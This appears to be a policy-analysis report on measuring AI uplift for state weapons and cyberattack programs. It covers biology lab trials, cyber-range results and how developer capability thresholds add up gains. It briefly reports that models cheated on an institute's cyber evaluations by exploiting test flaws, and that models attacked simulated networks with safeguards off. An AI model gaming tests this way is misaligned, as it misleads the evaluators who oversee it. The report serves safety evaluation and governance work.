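In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported an early trial in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's and a written plan involves no physical work. Researchers have since tested people using AI in real laboratories and AI systems carrying out long digital tasks alone.

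The largest public laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

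The trial had five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. On the first core task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a ratio of 1.25. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the whole sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the whole-sequence ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

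The gain at the first task may have carried through to the end of the chain undetected. In the multiplicative model, a ratio of 1.25 at one task and no change at the others would raise completion from 6.6 to 8.2 percent, or about one extra finisher in a group of 77. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

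It is also possible that the gain on the first core task did not help more people finish all three. More than half of the internet group passed the first task, but fewer than one in ten finished all three. Anyone able to do the hardest task could probably have done the first one without help, so the people whom AI got through the first task may have been the ones who would fail later, as in the weakest-link model.

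The step-by-step records give this reading some support. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of the second core task, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate, so an uplift there would appear only in a test of speed.

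In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that practical skill was not the only barrier, because the models frequently misled people. They also found that newer models give more accurate advice. If so, a step that held back the AI group in 2025 may no longer do so, and the trial is weaker evidence about 2026 models than its recent publication date suggests.

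Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks after the trial to get a more stable estimate. For a typical task of this kind, AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Three such gains would multiply to about 2.9 if they compounded in full, but the estimated gain for the core sequence in the same analysis was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is weak evidence for a shared limit, such as one hard task or the participant's ability, rather than full compounding, because both intervals include no effect.

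The AI group finished the first core task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, but Hong and colleagues found no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the sequence. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so some of the six days saved may have become slack.

Active Site's trial did not test the first and last steps of the chain, acquisition and delivery. Participants had an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni grants that an unrestricted model could help with the three middle steps of a five-step list, but sees acquisition and delivery as the big obstacles. The trial's results neither support nor contradict this view.

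### Better plans that still contain fatal errors

Trials still most often test written plans, because these are cheap and safe to grade. Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without its Claude models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten members, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

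A more recent Anthropic trial covers laboratory protocols, again on paper. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average score of 0.27 for the comparison group and 0.68 for the best-performing AI group, about 2.5 times as high. People using Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, or mistakes that would ruin the work, and people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 6.6.

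The two measures lead to very different conclusions about a whole chain. A plan with four critical failures does not work, however good the rest of it is. If such failures occurred at random and equally often in every plan, the share of plans with none would be exp(−4.3) ≈ 1.4 percent with Mythos Preview and exp(−6.6) ≈ 0.14 percent with Opus 4.6. Cutting the number of critical failures by about a third would then make flawless plans ten times as common, though still rare. Real plans vary more than this calculation allows, so flawless plans are probably more common than these figures and the ratio between the two shares is probably smaller. The trial fits the multiplicative model only under an assumption about how failures are distributed, because the summary does not give the share of plans without a critical failure.

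Other studies can measure uplift at many separate steps but can't show whether anyone could complete them all, because of how they assign the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on long computer-based biology tasks, but each typically completed just one.

### People attacking simulated networks

Cyberattack trials can show whole chains more clearly, because a computer can record every step and the attack can be confined to a simulated network. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The trial divided 157 people of different skill levels into a group with AI and a group without. The participants attempted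 three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. On the harder chains, almost nobody finished, with or without AI. The estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started.

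The multiplicative model predicts this pattern when the later steps differ in difficulty, because an early gain is multiplied by the chance of completing those steps. That chance was reasonable on the easy chain, so some of the gain carried through to the final result, but it was close to zero on the hard chains, where the result looked like a strict weakest link. One trial can therefore seem to support either model, depending on which chain an analyst looks at.

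The trial also measured speed, which few trials do. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither figure is statistically significant. Both compare only the people who succeeded, so they may understate the effect. If AI helps slow participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, their long times raise the AI group's average. The 1.4 figure is probably the better guide to how much AI would speed up a state's staff, but the technical participants were still well below the level of a professional attack team.

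Refusals also held the AI group back. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more further attempts. A government running its own copy of an openly available model could avoid most of these refusals.

### AI attacking networks alone

AISI also tests models without a human attacker, on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Anterola and colleagues call results from this range the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack, but warn that they do not measure success against real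 targets.

| Range | AI model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

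In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model at the time, Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to Blockport. That 38 percent gain in steps accompanied a rise in completed attacks from none to three in ten. AI Security Institute testers later ran an updated version of Mythos Preview on the same range, and it doubled the completion rate even though it was not a new model release.

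Long chains produce jumps like this even when the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose that developers repeatedly halve the rate at which a system fails a step, that all 32 steps are equally hard, and that the first failure ends the run:

| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

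The average number of steps rises fairly evenly, but completion stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. An evaluator who tracked only completed attacks would have missed the early gains in steps that gave warning of this increase, so partial progress is worth recording even in a chain that nobody can finish.

The real results fit this table only loosely. If every step were equally hard, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about a fifth of its runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, should have finished nearly half. Opus 4.6 finished none, and Mythos Preview finished three of ten. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6. This suggests that one or more hard steps around the middle of the chain stop most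 runs, and that the later steps are easier. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the pattern favours a mixture of the multiplicative and weakest-link models over a multiplicative model with equally hard steps.

### The hardest range

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, follows many standard defensive practices, and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. An unrelated technical fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

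Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. If Zero Energy had 32 equal steps, the failure rate per step would have to fall about ninefold to raise the completion rate from 10 percent to 78 percent. A simpler explanation is that the newer models could do something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. If so, the results would favour the weakest-link model, because one missing ability was holding back everything else. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The difference between the models may therefore be less sharp than the scores suggest.

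The conditions of the test limit what can be concluded from it about a complete attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so in effect they began with a foothold in the network.

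That error removed much of the first stage from the chain. The perfect scores therefore cover only the later stages, and the chance of gaining an initial foothold remains unmeasured. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because more time or better tools could raise them.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The older model thus took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much, although their completion rates were the same. Once a model finishes every run, only other measures can show further progress. Neither ratio measures uplift over human attackers, because no human team has attempted the range under the same conditions.

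*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 well-defined tasks at least once. On scenarios that require a full attack, its average success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gap between tasks and scenarios comes from the scoring, since one success in several tries is easier to get than a high average. Even so, solving nearly every separate task while failing about two in five full attacks fits the multiplicative model. On real software and hardware, neither AI model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

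A completed run is good evidence only if the model did what the evaluators intended. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test can skip the hardest step of a chain, making the chain look easier than it is. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

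### When someone is watching

Most ranges let an attacker fail any number of times. AI Security Institute (AISI) researchers say theirs have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Repeated attempts are also cheap. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts AISI's cost for one long range attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an openly available Chinese model. A model that completes three runs in ten would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Against a real target, a failed try might alert the defenders and spoil later ones.

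*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on networks with and without AI defenders. Across the networks, attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 percent of the time with them. In one scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

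Speed matters more once detection is possible. Suppose a security team has a constant 5 percent chance per hour of noticing an intruder. At its median time on Zero Energy of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's chance of finishing undetected would be exp(−0.05 × 42.6) ≈ 12 percent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be exp(−0.05 × 15.4) ≈ 46 percent. The two models have the same record on the undefended range, but the faster one would succeed almost four times as often against this team, provided that its speed did not make it more conspicuous. Nobody has published an actual test of this comparison.

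### Why physical work may not jump in the same way

Part of the success of AI on digital chains comes from quick feedback. A command works or fails within seconds, so the system can detect a mistake and try again. Suppose a chain has five steps and each attempt at a step has a 50 percent chance of success. Completing the chain takes ten attempts on average, which is 100 minutes if each attempt takes ten minutes but 20 weeks if each takes two weeks. The participants at Active Site could also make unlimited attempts, but they had only eight weeks.

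*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine. In the first two fields, a computer can check a proposed answer at almost no cost, so generating huge numbers of candidates is useful. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

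AI could compensate for slow experiments by choosing better ones, so that fewer rounds are needed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this ability on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Each AI agent saw the results available at the time and chose the next step, which the researchers compared with the laboratory's decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

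Astra needed a median of 5 minutes per decision and Opus 35. Saving half an hour makes almost no difference in a schedule where each experiment takes weeks. Avoiding one wrong experiment would save weeks, but the agents showed only modest skill at these decisions. One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they already have much of the knowledge but fail to apply it, a weakness that could disappear quickly. A low score does not prove that an agent's choice was bad, because the laboratory's own decision may not always have been the best one.

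These results support the additive and weakest-link models for physical stages at present, since the slow experiments still have to be done however fast the digital work is. They don't show that physical completion rates will rise gradually. If one barrier, such as poor choices or wrong advice, holds back most attempts, removing it could make those rates jump too. The jump would take longer to show up because each attempt takes longer to finish.

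### No trial resembles a state program

The people in these trials were novices, students or technical staff below expert level. No public trial has compared an experienced, well-funded team using AI with an equally good team that had the same laboratories, software and budget but no AI. The cyber ranges test AI with no human team at all. Every uplift figure therefore either comes from the wrong kind of actor or lacks a suitable baseline for judging how much AI would help a state program.

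It isn't clear whether the novice results should be adjusted up or down for experts. Aguirre and colleagues saw larger gains among novices, which would mean less uplift for experts. Hong and colleagues expect experts to make better use of AI, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask sharper questions. Both may be right about different tasks, with novices gaining more than experts where the model is reliable and less where it often errs.

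The trials also measure success much more often than anything else. A few measure speed, usually for a single task, and the cyber ranges report the cost of running the model. No trial has measured whether AI lets a team produce more at an acceptable quality, or whether it makes a long project harder for outsiders to notice. The invented program combined gains in success, time, output and concealment, and public trials give some evidence on only the first two.

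Better trials would be hard to run on whole programs. In the invented program, AI raised the chance of completion from 10.4 to 16.7 percent. A trial would need about 460 teams with AI and 460 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. Measuring time instead of completion would be far more practical. If a harmless project took some teams about 30 percent longer or shorter than average, roughly 30 teams in each group would be enough to detect a speedup of 1.25. An experiment of that size, with professional scientists on a multi-stage civilian project, would also show which stage held up each team.

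## What capability thresholds assume about combining gains

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anyone setting one for weapons programs has to decide whether several modest gains can cross it together, or whether only a gain at a decisive step counts. AI companies rarely state such a rule, but the wording of their thresholds usually implies one, and changing a few words can switch it from additive to weakest-link.

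### From many kinds of help to one barrier

In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state program's ability to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its three examples were designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes" and greatly lowering technical barriers. Any one of these was enough, and other kinds of help could count too. The text did not require the help to apply to the step that held the program back, so an evaluator could add up many modest gains.

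An appendix defined the threshold more narrowly, as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed team. This definition compares whole teams, so the evaluator has to work out how gains at separate stages would close the gap. It also covers only weaker teams that catch up, so AI that halved the schedule of an already world-class program would fit the main text but not the appendix.

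Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, partly because preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials did not settle how high it was, partly because more powerful models were available by the time a trial ended.

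By April, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to obtain and use weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Significant help at one stage may not bring a program any closer to a weapon, so a threshold that requires only help will count gains that do not matter.

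Anthropic revised the threshold again in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic describes AI that can replace scarce human expertise, which it calls "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thus identifies expertise as the binding step, but it also tests the whole chain by asking whether a well-resourced team could, with the model's help, get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and the "small number" might be hundreds.

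AI that improved every stage by a quarter would not cross this threshold unless the gains together replaced the specialist. This test makes sense for a rich team of recent graduates, which probably lacks such a specialist. A state program may already employ several, and its main barrier may be bad management, as it was in many of the historical programs. AI could then help the program a great deal without crossing the threshold, whose wording no longer mentions state programs.

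### The overall pace of research

Another threshold in the same policy covers AI that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic lists weapons development among these fields, along with energy, robotics and AI itself. For now it tests for this ability only in AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could soon lead to the other threats.

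One way to cross the threshold is to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progas two years did before. A comparable rule for a weapons program would set a limit on the speedup of the whole program, regardless of where the gains came from. To reach that limit, the invented program would have to finish in 36 months instead of 72. Without help at Stage C, it could do so only if the other four stages took no time.

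In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants to detect self-reinforcing AI progress, and a steady trend may simply continue. That reason does not apply to weapons. If sanctions lengthened a program's schedule from 72 to 144 months and AI brought it back to 72, an observer would see no acceleration, but the state would have its weapon six years earlier than without AI.

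### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns levels to the capabilities it tracks, including biological and chemical ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented pathways. Under the biology and chemistry definitions that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the full technical cycle without human intervention.

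Either condition is enough for Critical, but each describes a complete result rather than a gain at one stage. Suppose a state used AI to speed up every stage of work on a familiar weapon by a quarter. Its staff are not novices, its weapon is not new, and people still do much of the work, so the AI could help the program without meeting either level. OpenAI also listed nuclear and radiological risks among the areas where it was still developing threat models and tests.

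OpenAI may soon change this framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. But *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI was still using the either-or definition when it assessed the cyber abilities of its Astra model before release. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included evaluations for the Critical biological level, which Anterola and colleagues had not found in any published assessment in July. The company rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

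Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, which Anterola and colleagues also quote, concerns uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each kind of attack as a product:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

Gains in these factors multiply, so an evaluator can't dismiss a gain merely because it doesn't help with the hardest step. However, the formula fits a state program poorly, because there is only one program and the harm depends on whether the government ever uses its weapon, which no test of an AI model can measure.

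A total across many attackers can also hide a change in what one state could do. In the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, 73 percent of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. They assume that restricting access to a model reduces harm in proportion to the restriction. That may be roughly right for a large number of criminals, but a state may need only one working account or one stolen copy of the model.

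### Two invented AI systems

Following these approaches, a developer could base a threshold on the sum of scores for the gains in each dimension, on the binding step alone, or on the estimated effect on the whole program.

Suppose a developer has to judge two AI systems by what they would do for the invented program. The broad system improves the speed, cost, capacity and chance of success of every stage by a factor of 1.25, and the discovery rate by the same factor. The narrow system improves the same four quantities threefold at Stage C and changes nothing else. The broad system raises the chance of success at stages A, B and E to the maximum of 100 percent.

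| Quantity | Without AI | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 72 | 57.6 | 48 |
| Cost (units of money) | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Chance that every stage succeeds | 10.4% | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| Chance of staying hidden | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Yearly output if finished (units) | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected yearly output (units) | 0.23 | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| Overall factor | 1.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

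The narrow system helps the program more on every measure except secrecy, where the two systems are almost equal. Expected yearly output combines success, secrecy and capacity as in the earlier calculation.

The limits for the three designs are also invented. For the score, an uplift of at least 1.1 earns one point and an uplift of at least 2 earns two points. The evaluator scores four quantities at each of the five stages, plus the discovery rate, and the system crosses the threshold at 10 points.

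| Design | Limit | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 10 points | 21: crossed | 8: not crossed |
| Gate on Stage C | Uplift of 2 | 1.25: not crossed | 3: crossed |
| Whole-program estimate | Expected output tripled | 4.2: crossed | 9.2: crossed |

The score and the gate lead to opposite decisions on both systems. Under the score, the developer would add safeguards to the broad system and release the narrow one without them, even though the program's expected output would be more than twice as high with the narrow one.

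### Scores

The score is misleading because it counts gains at any stage, whether or not they raise output. An AI that doubled the capacity of every stage except C would earn 8 points, as many as the narrow system, but the program would still produce 4 units a year. Adding raw percentage gains instead of points would also reverse the order of the two systems, giving the broad one 525 and the narrow one 800.

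An additive score is easy to produce because nobody needs to know which stage limits the program, and it is transparent because an outsider can check the addition. It also has a sound basis when gains are small and the stages are not too unequal, because almost every way of averaging them then reduces to a weighted sum. However, the weights should reflect how much each stage matters, and equal points ignore that.

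For chances of success, an evaluator can make a sum exact by adding the logarithms of the gains, which is equivalent to using the multiplicative model. Five 1.25-fold gains then score 1.12 and one threefold gain scores 1.10, so the two systems score almost the same. The sum overstates the total only if a stage's chance of success reaches 100 percent.

### Gates

A developer that checked only Stage C would miss the broad system, which quadruples expected output. This check can also become outdated. Once the program has the narrow system, Stage D limits its output, but an evaluator still checking only Stage C would record no gain from another AI that improved Stage D.

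Small gains at C itself can together exceed the limit unnoticed if the developer compares each new model only with the previous one. Four successive gains of 1.25 multiply to 2.44, which is above the limit of 2, though none would cross it alone. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Because testing is slow and expensive, a developer can test a single bottleneck step, or gate, far more thoroughly than 20 steps. A threshold based on a gate also produces fewer false alarms than one worded as "significantly help". It works best for an actor that finds every other step easy, since gains on those steps then change little. A developer could reduce the risk that the bottleneck moves unnoticed by reviewing the gate on a fixed schedule and monitoring the next-hardest steps.

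### Whole-program estimates

The program estimate ranks the two systems correctly, but only because the invented program has a complete table of numbers. If Stage D could handle 5 units a year instead of 10, the narrow system's factor would fall from 9.2 to 4.6. Even a seemingly minor choice, such as whether the systems multiply the odds of success at each stage or the probability, can reverse a verdict. If they multiplied the odds by 1.25 and 3, their factors would be 2.2 and 5.7, and the broad system would no longer cross the threshold.

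For a real program, most of these numbers would be expert guesses. The experts who reviewed Righetti's model of lone actors disagreed so widely that their ranges for some parameters did not overlap.

Some errors matter less than they seem to. A threshold on uplift needs only the ratio between the results with and without AI, so the chances of success at stages the AI does not affect cancel out. Halving or doubling the discovery rate keeps the narrow system's factor between 8.3 and 11.2. An estimate also makes every assumption explicit, so a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the whole method.

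When a computer can run an entire chain of steps, measurement can replace most of the guesses. Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold that a model crosses if it ever completes a full simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They find that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, would have crossed it. In practice, only GPT-5.5 triggered a company threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. Nobody can run a state weapons program as a test, so trials of single steps and partial chains can replace only some of the guesses.

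A developer could also combine the two designs and add safeguards if either the gate or the program estimate showed that a threshold had been crossed. A large gain at Stage C would then trigger safeguards even if the experts disagreed about everything else, and broad gains could still trigger them through the program estimate, but there would be more false alarms.

### Who could supply the numbers

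Each design needs a different amount of information. A score requires only the AI's gains, which the developer can measure. A gate also requires knowing which step is binding. An estimate for the invented program uses 21 numbers, and one for a real program would need many more.

Intelligence agencies, government weapons laboratories and former participants hold most of the knowledge about real programs, and much of it is classified. The model's developer doesn't have this knowledge, and an intelligence agency that has some of it may not know the model.

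A government body with security-cleared staff could compare a developer's test results with classified knowledge of state programs, then give the developer a verdict without revealing the figures behind it. Anthropic's plans for sharing information are a partial precedent. For its 2025 threshold on people with basic technical training, Anthropic kept a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it treated as sensitive but planned to share with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. For novel weapons, it now also plans to identify the most worrying pathways and share them with policymakers. In both cases, information goes mainly from the company to others, while a threshold for state programs would also need classified knowledge to reach the company, at least in the form of a verdict.

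Outside review alone would not solve this. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review of any report, which may be public or private. Reviewers must understand AI tests and how they can mislead, but the policy does not require them to know anything about weapons programs. They see almost everything, except what the law forbids the company to share, which could include the classified figures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports "largely rely on self-reporting".

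If the numbers never become available, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule is cautious, but with so little evidence, it could require the strongest safeguards for almost every capable model. The opposite rule could let through a system like the narrow one, because nobody outside the program could prove that Stage C was the problem.

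### What naming the binding step would reveal

Publishing a precise capability threshold would show which step experts consider hardest. A government with a program under way probably knows where it is stuck, though it might learn how much outsiders know. A government about to start one would learn more, such as where to spend money first and whether to look for another route. Anyone trying to get around an AI system's safeguards would learn which requests the developer watches most closely.

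The harm from describing a gate depends on how specific the description is. The phrase "scarce human expertise" adds almost nothing to published histories, but a list of the particular skills would reveal much more. The harm also depends on whether a program can avoid the gated step. In the 200-task nuclear project, knowing in advance which tasks outsiders would delay saved the state very little time, because it had no good way around them.

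If the developer changed a secret gate, outsiders could not tell whether it did so because the binding step had moved or so that a new model would pass. The developer could publish the type of threshold, the date of its last review and the verdict, and let cleared reviewers check the binding step. A whole-program estimate is easier to publish because a single ratio does not identify the stage behind it. A threefold rise in the chance of success could come from one stage or from gains of about 25% at each of five stages.
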